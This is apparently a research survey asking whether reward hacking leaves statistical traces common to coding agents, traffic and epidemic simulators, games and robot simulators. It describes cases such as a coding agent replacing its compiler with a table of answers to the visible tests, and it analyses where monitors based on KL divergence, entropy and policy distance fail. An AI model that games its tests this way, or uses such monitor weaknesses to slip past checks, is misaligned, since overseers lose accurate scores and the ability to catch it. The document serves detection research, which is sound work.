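# Are There Domain-Independent Statistical Signatures of an Optimizer Exploiting Its Evaluator?

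## What a statistical signature of exploitation would have to show

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system raises its score without doing the work that the score is meant to measure. It can arise wherever ratings of a system's attempts shape what the system does next. Researchers have found it in video games, simulated robots, chatbots and programs that write code. A single monitor could detect reward hacking in all of these settings only if it left a measurable trace common to them all.

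*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of exploitation. The researchers asked coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise software on their own, to build a C compiler. The agents could see one set of tests but not a second set, which combined the same features and added no new requirements. One run produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later the same run produced a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests, which the agent had generated with an existing compiler. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it compared candidates only by the visible tests.

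An optimizer is any process that changes or selects behaviour to raise a score; here it was the search procedure. The evaluator is whatever assigns the score. Here it was the visible test suite, but it may also be a hand-written reward function, a simulator, a model that predicts human ratings or a language model acting as judge. The proxy score is the score the evaluator assigns. The true score is how well the behaviour does what the designers wanted, and the hidden tests served as an estimate of it. Exploitation means raising the proxy score through the evaluator's flaws without a matching rise in the true score.

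Most systems have no hidden tests. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a program learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It averaged 20% more points than human players, and nothing in the points showed that it hadn't finished the race.

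### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. It concerns policies. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action or word in each situation. Write $J(\pi)$ for the score that policy $\pi$ earns on average. A proxy is hackable with respect to the true score if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

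$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In words, some change of policy raises the expected proxy score while lowering the expected true score.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth one point to the owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy score from 0 to 1 and lowers its true score from 2 to 1, so this proxy is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe, at least for a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't, because leaving out the kitchen changes the score by at most one point, which is never enough to reverse the ranking.

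Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true score does, or if one of the two scores is constant. For example, a policy can choose at random, with any odds, whether to follow the best available policy or the worst. Suppose some other policy scores the same as a 30% chance of the best on the proxy, and the same as a 70% chance of the best on the true score. A policy with a 50% chance of the best then beats it on the proxy but loses to it on the true score, which makes the proxy hackable. This can be avoided only if the two percentages agree for every policy, which means that the two scores rank all policies identically.

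Almost any evaluator in practical use is hackable, but knowing this is little help in telling whether a given system is exploiting it. Skalse and colleagues point out that hackability does not guarantee hacking, since an optimizer may never find a policy that exploits the evaluator. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition, which counts an optimized policy as reward hacking when its true reward falls below that of a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic task. This definition is closer to what a monitor needs because it concerns the policy that training actually produced. It also requires someone to supply the base policy, a requirement that will recur.

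### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The usual short form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

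- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error, as in *Embedded Agency* (2019), where a basketball team drafts its players by height alone.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when the wind exceeds what a wind gauge can measure.
- Causal: the person using the measure intervenes in a way that cuts the link between it and the goal, as when a teacher raises grades by changing them.
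- Adversarial: another agent with different goals works on the measure, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the four kinds often occur together. They may leave different statistical traces, though, which is one reason to doubt that a single signature covers them all. In a simple model of the regressional kind, the proxy score is the true score plus an independent error, and the true score and the error follow bell curves of equal width centred on zero. Attempts with a proxy score of 2 then have an average true score of 1, and attempts with a proxy score of 4 have an average true score of 2. The gap between the scores has doubled, but the work has still improved. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses this model and finds only a weak effect when the error follows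 a bell curve. When extreme errors are much more common, following a power law with a thicker tail than the true score's, the proxy and true scores become negatively correlated among the attempts with the highest proxy scores, so picking those attempts means picking bad work.

The other kinds are harder to model in advance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal kind, in which long answers tend to be good only because informative answers are long, so an optimizer can add length without improving quality. The paper also warns that its fitted curves may fail once a policy is capable enough to actively manipulate the evaluator.

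### How optimizers move a policy

Suppose a language model responds to a request with a careful answer half the time and a shortcut the other half, and a flawed evaluator scores the shortcut 1 and the careful answer 0. Reinforcement learning samples answers, scores them and adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. A few updates might raise the shortcut's probability from 50% to 60%, and many updates might raise it to 90%. Best-of-n selection draws n answers from the unchanged network and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 4, at least one answer is a shortcut 94% of the time, so selection returns a shortcut about as often as the network does after many updates.

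KL divergence measures how far such a process has moved a policy from a reference policy, usually the model before training. It is the sum, over all possible answers, of the new probability times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Moving from 50/50 to 90/10 gives 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and no movement gives zero. For best-of-n selection, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the divergence never exceeds ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for four draws and 3.6 for a hundred. The four-draw example above has a divergence of 0.46.

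Policy entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are, without using a reference policy. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability of the choice made. Entropy is 0.69 for the 50/50 policy, 0.33 for the 90/10 policy, and zero for a policy that always gives the same answer. For language models, *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) computes entropy at each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages it over many responses. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because it concentrates probability on rewarded choices. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training a search agent, reports a fall in entropy from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

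If the evaluator is instead sound and training moves 90% of the probability to the careful answer, the KL divergence is still 0.37 and the entropy still 0.33. Both numbers measure the size of a change but not its direction. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to using KL divergence as a monitor, and adds that a policy can adopt a shortcut such as flattery with very little divergence.

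### Three demands on a signature

A signature is a statistic whose value separates exploitation from honest improvement. It must detect exploitation when it occurs without also flagging honest improvement, and it must do so in a new domain without anyone redesigning or recalibrating it.

The first two demands have standard measures. If 50 of 1,000 attempts are exploits and a detector raises 80 alarms, 40 of them correct, its recall (the share of exploits it catches) is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Its false-alarm rate (the share of honest attempts it flags) is 40 out of 950, or about 4%. Precision depends heavily on how common exploits are. If only 10 of the 1,000 attempts were exploits, a detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate would catch 8 of them and raise about 42 false alarms, for a precision of 16%. Precision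 measured in an experiment full of deliberate exploits is therefore a poor guide to precision in a system where they are rare.

All three figures depend on the threshold at which the detector raises an alarm. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that the detector ranks a random exploit above a random honest attempt. If two exploits get suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest attempts get 0.6 and 0.1, the detector ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank honest attempts above exploits. *hacktrace* (2026) tests detectors for shortcuts in code generation. Those trained to spot successful shortcuts separated them from honest passes with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.93, but scored only 0.47 and 0.16 at separating failed shortcuts from honest failures, a weakness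 that testing only on successes would not have revealed.

Good averages are most misleading about whether a signature works in new domains. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to identify exploits in transcripts from several public datasets. The best reached an AUROC of 0.962 on the pooled data. But with a single threshold for all the datasets, four of the strongest models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of long, tool-using tasks than on the rest. Those two datasets also differ from the others in length, format and type of exploit, so the cause of the drop is unclear, but an engineer who applied the detector to such tasks would see the drop whatever its cause. Detectors that learn from examples can do even worse. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a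 detector transferred fairly well between flattery and padded answers, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfers involving gamed code reached only 0.55 to 0.62, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### The candidates and what each must observe

Three candidate signatures are passive, meaning that they use what a system does during ordinary training or operation. The most direct is the gap between proxy and true scores. Zhao and colleagues compute it as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate, which gives 97 points for the table of stored answers and 10 for the genuine compiler. Computing the gap requires some access to the true score, if only for a sample of attempts. Getting that access takes a lot of work, which has to be repeated in each domain. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) had five experts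 propose true objectives for each of 15 simulated environments and rate them over three rounds until at least 80% agreed. Subtraction also requires the two scores to share a scale, as two pass rates do. Points in a boat race and places at the finish do not, and Shihab and colleagues instead track the ratio and the correlation of the two scores against a baseline from normal episodes. A small gap doesn't prove much either, as Zhao and colleagues concede, because a finite set of hidden tests can miss the same faults that the visible ones missed.

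An abnormal score distribution is easier to look for, since the check requires only the proxy scores and a record of what normal scores look like. Shihab and colleagues feed a detector with statistics such as skewness (how lopsided the scores are), kurtosis (how much weight lies in the extremes) and the number of sudden jumps. Another of their detectors flags any score that lies above the upper quartile by more than three times the distance between the quartiles. If the middle half of scores runs from 40 to 60, it flags scores above 120. People use such rules in the hope that exploits reach scores that honest work cannot, but an honest breakthrough might well exceed the threshold too. On a test suite whose scores stop at 100, no score could exceed it, and the compiler made of stored answers would pass as a strong but ordinary result.

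Measuring a shift in policy entropy requires only the probabilities that the policy assigns to its choices, not a true score or any other score. Developers can log these probabilities during training, but an outsider who sees only finished answers can at best estimate them. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that in ordinary reinforcement learning with automatic checks, performance rises as entropy falls. Because entropy also falls in healthy runs, a shift would count as a signature of exploitation only if its speed, size or timing differed from the shift that normal learning produces.

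More sensitive statistics may not make the passive approach work in every case, since *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that a training record can look the same with or without exploits. The alternative is to change the task or the evaluator on purpose and see how the score responds. The stored-answer compiler shows why this could work. It recognised each test program by a code computed from the program's exact text. Adding a comment, which doesn't change what a C program does, would have made the lookup fail but would not have affected a genuine compiler. Such a test doesn't need a true score for each attempt, but it requires rerunning the system or the evaluator under altered conditions and knowing which alterations should make no difference. Those alterations are easy to identify for a compiler but much harder for a chatbot's advice, where a change of tone may be part of what makes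 an answer good.

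## Simulated traffic, epidemics and video games

A simulator can compute the true score of every attempt as easily as the proxy score, so researchers who look for signatures in simulators can check each alarm against the true score. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, one of the first systematic studies of reward hacking, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on flawed proxy scores in four simulated environments and then measured the policies' true scores.

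In the traffic environment, the policy controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars, while the other cars follow a standard model of human driving. In the epidemic environment, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the policy receives test results each day and tightens, loosens or keeps the social-distancing rules. In the third environment, the policy gives insulin every five minutes to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

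Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies for these environments, each with one of three kinds of flaw. Some gave the designers' aims the wrong weights, for example by penalising lane changes too little. Others used a different quantity from the intended one, such as average speed instead of commute time. One measured traffic only near the point where cars merge.

Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of many sizes on each proxy. The largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest. For five of the nine proxies, the true score fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it dropped sharply at a certain size, where the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. They call this a phase transition.

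### Sudden changes with model size

The clearest transition occurred where a ramp joins a highway. The true score rewards short commutes, while the proxy rewards a high average speed. With a small neural network, the autonomous car merges, and the cars already on the highway slow down a little to let it in. With a larger network, the car stops on the ramp and stays there, so the highway traffic doesn't have to slow down. The average speed rises because far more cars are on the highway than on the ramp, but anyone stuck on the ramp never finishes their commute.

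Suppose 18 cars drive along the highway at 20 metres per second while two others merge at 15, for an average speed of 19.5. If the two merging cars stop and the other 18 speed up to 25, the average rises to 22.5, although the two stopped cars never arrive.

The epidemic and insulin cases are less clear-cut. The epidemic proxy left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the true score fell because strict rules are unpopular when few people are visibly ill. In the insulin case, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true score was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. The larger networks'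 treatment cost more overall, so they must have used more than about 4,200 extra units for each visit they prevented.

Many doctors would call that good treatment. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, uses the same glucose simulator but reverses the roles, so the patient's health is the true score and the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives insulin generously could therefore count as exploitation in one study and as honest improvement in the other. A statistic computed from the policy's behaviour alone would have the same value in both studies, so it couldn't classify the policy correctly in both.

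Greater capability didn't always lead to exploitation. In one Riverraid task, the proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true score was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so the two scores mostly rose together. Some policies did exploit a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the simulation kept running.

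Besides network size, Pan and colleagues varied two other aspects of capability: training time and how precisely the policy could choose its actions. With a second Riverraid proxy, which penalised jerky movement too little, the true score rose and then fell as training continued, although larger networks had not made it fall. In traffic, when the policy could choose its accelerations more finely, the true score dropped while the proxy score stayed about the same, so someone watching only the proxy would have seen nothing unusual.

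Studies of language models have since found the opposite trend. Zhao and colleagues found that more capable coding agents had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests. Both strong and weak agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weak ones failed more of the hidden ones. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the rate of hacking under the better of two reward designs fell from 25.5% in a model with 2 billion parameters to 11.9% in one with 32 billion. A likely explanation is that greater capability helps a policy find exploits, as on the ramp, but also lets it complete tasks that a weaker policy can only appear to complete. Which effect is larger depends on the task, so model size is a poor guide to whether a model is exploiting its evaluator.

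Sudden changes, however, do occur outside simulators. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on a flawed set of tests. Its pass rate on those tests rose to 86%, but its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then collapsed to 12%. A developer who extrapolated from the first hundred steps would have expected both rates to keep rising.

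### Why a good proxy can turn bad

A proxy can be exploited even when its scores correlate positively with the true scores. Pan and colleagues ran policies 30 times each and computed the correlation between their proxy and true scores, both for the policy with the highest proxy score and for one from the first 1% of training. The correlation was lower after training, but in most cases it was still strongly positive, even where the true score had fallen. It was negative only in the merging task with average speed as the proxy. The correlation did carry some information, since the most strongly correlated pairs of scores showed no exploitation and the negatively correlated pair showed the most.

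This is possible because a correlation across runs of one policy doesn't depend on the policy's average scores. Suppose three runs of an early policy have proxy scores of 1, 2 and 3 and true scores of 5, 6 and 7. After training, three runs have proxy scores of 11, 12 and 13 and true scores of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect in both cases, even though training raised the average proxy score by 10 and lowered the average true score by 4.

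Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically how optimizing a proxy can raise the true score at first and lower it later. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a table of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A policy's average score is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the proxy and the true score each have one direction in which they rise fastest. The angle between the two directions measures how much the proxy differs from the true score.

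Training pushes the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true score's is under 90 degrees, the true score rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid, where it has stopped taking some action and can't take it any less. It then moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true score.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the proxy rises fastest straight up, along (0, 1), and the true score rises fastest up and to the right, along (0.8, 0.6), which is 53 degrees away. Moving one unit straight up raises the proxy by 1 and the true score by 0.6. Suppose the policy then meets an edge that runs up and to the left, along (−0.8, 0.6). Moving one unit along this edge raises the proxy by 0.6 but changes the true score by 0.8 × (−0.8) + 0.6 × 0.6, or −0.28. If the edge ran up and to the right, along (0.8,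 0.6), the same movement would raise the true score by 1. The proxy rises by 0.6 in both cases, so its value can't be used to tell which edge the policy is following.

To find out how common such reversals are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments such as grids, trees and random networks of states, and paired each with random true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true score rose and then fell as they optimized the proxy harder. The falls were larger when the angle between the rewards was wider, but the number of states made no significant difference. Because the rewards were random, the 19.3% is weak evidence of how often proxies written by people will fail. The experiment shows that the effect can occur without a large neural network or a complicated world.

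The geometry also gives a rule for stopping training in time. If the proxy is scaled to gain at most 1 per unit of movement, and the angle between the proxy and the true score is known to be at most θ, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ. In the flat example, sin θ is 0.8, so the policy may move through the interior, where the gain is 1, but must stop at either edge, where the gain is 0.6.

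In the experiments, this rule prevented every reversal. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the true score on average, depending on the environment, because it stopped many policies that would have kept improving. As a signature, the proxy's gain per unit of movement had perfect recall but raised many false alarms. The rule also requires a bound on θ, and a developer can only be confident of one after comparing the proxy with the true score somewhere.

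### Polynomaly and the trusted policy

Pan and colleagues wanted a detector that could work without the true score. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, instead supplies a trusted policy, which humans have checked and found acceptable though not the best possible. The detector has to classify other policies as acceptable or problematic. One of the three researchers gave each policy its correct label by comparing its true score with those of other policies, and the benchmark excludes ambiguous policies.

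The detectors run the unknown policy and pause at regular intervals, every ten steps in traffic and every step in the epidemic. At each pause they compare the probabilities that the unknown policy assigns to its possible actions, P, with the probabilities that the trusted policy would assign in the same situation, Q. They measure the difference in one of two ways:

$$\text{Jensen–Shannon} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

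$$\text{Hellinger} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance are both zero when the policies agree. Unlike KL divergence, both stay finite when one policy takes an action that the other never takes. If the unknown policy brakes with probability 0.9 and the trusted policy with probability 0.5, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.10 and the Hellinger distance is 0.11.

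A detector then reduces the distances from a run to one number, either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest). A traffic run of 270 steps gives 27 distances. If 26 of them are zero and one is 0.6, the mean is 0.02 but the range is 0.6, so the range can detect a policy that behaves oddly at a single moment. A policy that differs from the trusted one by the same large amount throughout has a high mean and a range of zero.

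The table gives the AUROC of three detectors on five tasks, where guessing would give 50%.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, area too small | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed replaces commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
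| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The mean Jensen–Shannon detector scores 88.9% on the highway bottleneck, where four lanes narrow to one, and 45.2% on the epidemic. The range of Hellinger distances does best on the epidemic but scores only 57.1% on one of the merging tasks. Every detector scores below 60% on at least one task. An engineer would need labelled examples from each task to pick the best detector for it, and a domain-independent signature is supposed to avoid that kind of recalibration.

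The samples are also very small. The bottleneck task has nine problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 27 pairs. An AUROC of 88.9% means the detector ranked 24 of them correctly. Each acceptable policy appears in nine pairs, so ranking one of them differently could change the AUROC by up to 33 percentage points. The epidemic task's 45.2% is 19 correct pairs out of 42, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

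Pan and colleagues also report the best F-1 score that each detector can reach at any threshold. F-1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. On the merging task with wrong weights, all three detectors reach 0.824, which is no better than flagging every policy. Seven of the ten policies there are problematic, so flagging all ten would give a recall of 100%, a precision of 70% and an F-1 score of 0.824.

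Larger samples would not remove the main difficulty, which is that these distances, like KL divergence, don't show whether a change is an improvement. Suppose the trusted policy merges clumsily and makes several cars brake, while one new policy merges smoothly and another parks on the ramp. Both new policies choose different accelerations from the trusted one, and the policy that parks won't necessarily be farther from it. In the merging task where speed replaced commute time, the trusted policy was a network with a single hidden layer of four units, so almost any skilled driver would look unusual beside it.

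### Comparing the states that policies reach

Distances between actions can also be too small to reveal a disaster. *Correlated Proxies* gives an example from the glucose simulator, where a policy that saves money by giving slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions. But the shortfall accumulates, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A detector that compared glucose levels would detect this problem, though one that compared doses might miss it.

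The paper proves that the problem is general. For any penalty based on how far actions move from the reference policy's, some environment exists where a policy improves its penalised proxy score while its true score falls. The proof covers KL divergence and a broad family of similar measures, and it uses an environment with a one-way exit. In one version, the reference policy takes the exit with a probability of 1% at each step, and another policy takes it with a probability of 2%. The KL divergence between their choices is only 0.004 at each step, but after 100 steps the first policy has left 63% of the time and the second 87% of the time. If the proxy scores the far side of the exit highly and the true score penalises it, this small change in action raises the proxy score and lowers the true score.

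For this reason *Correlated Proxies* compares occupancy measures. It assumes that designers choose a proxy because it works for behaviour they have seen. Its definition therefore requires the proxy's correlation with the true score, r, to be above zero across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. With typical human driving as the reference, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. In all five environments tested, the correlation held under the reference policy and broke down after training on the proxy. This doesn't contradict the positive correlations that Pan and colleagues found after training, because they compared whole runs, while *Correlated Proxies* compares single moments within runs.

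The distance that *Correlated Proxies* uses between occupancy measures is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. For each state and action, divide the new policy's frequency by the reference policy's, average this ratio over what the new policy does, and subtract 1. Moving from 50/50 to 90/10 gives 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 − 1, or 0.64. The divergence grows very quickly when a policy spends time where the reference policy rarely goes, as a car parked on a ramp does. The researchers prove that

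$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi)-J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where π_ref is the reference policy and each σ is the standard deviation of a score under it.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by one standard deviation. With a divergence of 1, the true score must have improved by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5 standard deviations. With a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true score may have gone up or down. The paper counts a policy as reward hacking if its true score falls below the reference policy's. The formula can rule this out but can't confirm it. It improves on Polynomaly's distances because it compares the distance with the proxy's gain. It also needs true scores only for the reference policy's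 behaviour, to estimate r. The guarantee doesn't apply if the new policy does anything that the reference policy never does.

The experiments tested prevention rather than detection. The researchers trained policies on the proxy score minus a penalty for distance from the reference policy. They couldn't compute occupancy measures exactly, so they trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimated the distance from its output. The table shows the median true score over five training runs for the best version of each kind of penalty. Higher scores are better, and traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

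| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions | not tested |

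(In the tomato-watering grid, a robot can stand in a sprinkler from which every plant appears to be watered.)

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its reference policy. Penalising occupancy worked better than penalising actions in all four environments where the two differ. The margin was wide for glucose, where penalising actions did not improve on the reference policy. This is good evidence that the states a policy reaches matter more than how unusual its individual actions look.

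This is weaker evidence for a measure that works everywhere. The researchers used the true score to choose the strength of each penalty, and a developer in practice wouldn't have that score. The best version also varied by task, with counts of states alone working best for the epidemic and counts of states together with actions working best for traffic. For a language model that gives a single answer to each prompt, comparing occupancy is the same as comparing actions, so the distinction that helped so much with insulin disappears. The researchers expect it to return as developers train language models on long conversations and tool use.

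### What came after the 2022 detectors

Later work has mostly treated prevention and detection separately. On prevention, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) objects that the earlier method relies on one fixed proxy, although designers rarely know exactly how well their proxy tracks the true score. The new method trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst true score that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. It also gives a tighter guarantee, raising the minimum improvement in the example with a divergence of 1 from 0.5 standard deviations to 0.8. Across five environments, its policies did better in the worst case than those from *Correlated Proxies*. It still depends on a reference policy and an assumed value of r.

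Detection has moved towards language models. Polynomaly contains 74 policies, whereas Quan and colleagues assembled 92,761 examples. Their language-model detectors don't need a trusted policy. Beigi and colleagues instead show the model under training a fixed solution and ask whether it is correct, whether the tests would accept it and what flaw in the tests would explain that. The model's answers predicted later exploitation while the rate of visible exploitation was still low.

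Neither approach transfers directly to the ramp, because a traffic policy outputs only accelerations and can't answer questions about its evaluator. Shihab and colleagues use only numerical records, which exist in every domain, and combine several detectors instead of using a single distance.

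## Robots trained in simulators

Pan and colleagues computed both scores in the same simulated world, so they could ignore how it differed from the physical world. Engineers who train robots in simulators can't, because the robots must later work in reality. A simulator's physics engine, which calculates how bodies move and collide, only approximates real physics, so a policy may earn a high score with movements that no real robot could make.

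*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a 1994 experiment in which Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures, hoping for fast walkers. He scored each creature by the horizontal speed of its centre of mass. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that scored well by falling over.

In another of their cases, two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to shut themselves in, and the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. Surfing worked because agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The score correctly recorded that the seekers had found the hiders, but their method would be impossible under real physics. The hiders also exploited a bug, pushing ramps into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall, where the seekers couldn't use them.

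A real tower would topple much as a simulated one does and get a similar score, because the flaw is in what Sims chose to measure. Box surfing would fail on a real machine because it relies on a flaw in the simulator's physics. Testing on real machines can therefore expose errors in the physics, but not a poorly chosen score.

### Sliding along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) measured how much one physics flaw distorted the scores of navigation agents trained in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. Each agent receives camera images and the distance and direction to a goal. It can turn, move forward 25 centimetres or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal.

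The main score, success weighted by path length (SPL), is zero for a failed trip. For a successful trip, it is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, so an agent that travels 10 metres when the shortest route is 8 metres scores 0.8.

In the Habitat simulator, an agent that hit an obstacle slid along it instead of stopping. Many simulators and video games work this way because it makes movement smooth for human players. Agents learned to cut corners by running into obstacles and sliding round them, whereas a real robot stops when its bump sensors touch something. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end, so the recorded route could pass through a wall.

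To find out how much this mattered, Kadian and colleagues trained nine agents, varying the camera input, the simulated motor noise and whether sliding was on during training. They arranged cardboard boxes in a laboratory room in three layouts and scanned each layout to build a simulated replica. Each agent made the same five trips three times in each layout, both in the replica and on a small wheeled robot in the room. The 405 real trips took about 40 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

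They compared the results using the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the agents' simulated scores $s_i$ and their real scores $r_i$:

$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})(r_i-\bar{r})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar{r})^2}}$$

A bar marks an average over agents. If three agents score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in simulation and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in reality, the SRCC is 1. If their real scores are instead 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, the SRCC is −0.5.

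Under the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a navigation contest that allowed sliding, the SRCC was 0.60 for SPL and only 0.18 for the success rate. All but one of the agents succeeded on nearly every simulated trip, while their success rates in the real room varied widely. The researchers then tried eleven levels of motor noise, each with sliding on and off, to find the combination with the highest SRCC. The best combination, no sliding and no noise, raised the SRCC to 0.875 for SPL and 0.844 for success. The number of pairs of agents that the simulator ranked in the wrong order by SPL fell from 9 to 5, out of 36. The contest had also used no noise, so disabling sliding accounted for the whole improvement.

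With only nine agents, these coefficients are imprecise. A standard 95% interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.55 to 0.75. The researchers also measured the improvement on the same nine agents they used to pick the best settings. The agents' individual SPL scores are more informative than the coefficients.

| Camera input | Motor noise in training | Sliding in training | Real room | Simulated, sliding on | Simulated, sliding off |
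|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.5 | off | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Depth | 1.0 | off | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Depth estimated from colour | 0.5 | off | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Depth estimated from colour | 1.0 | off | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Colour | 0.5 | off | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Colour | 1.0 | off | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Depth | 0 | on | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Depth estimated from colour | 0 | on | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
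| Colour | 0 | on | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Eight of the nine agents scored higher in simulation than in the real room when sliding was on. When it was off, six of the nine had simulation scores within 0.04 of their real-room scores.

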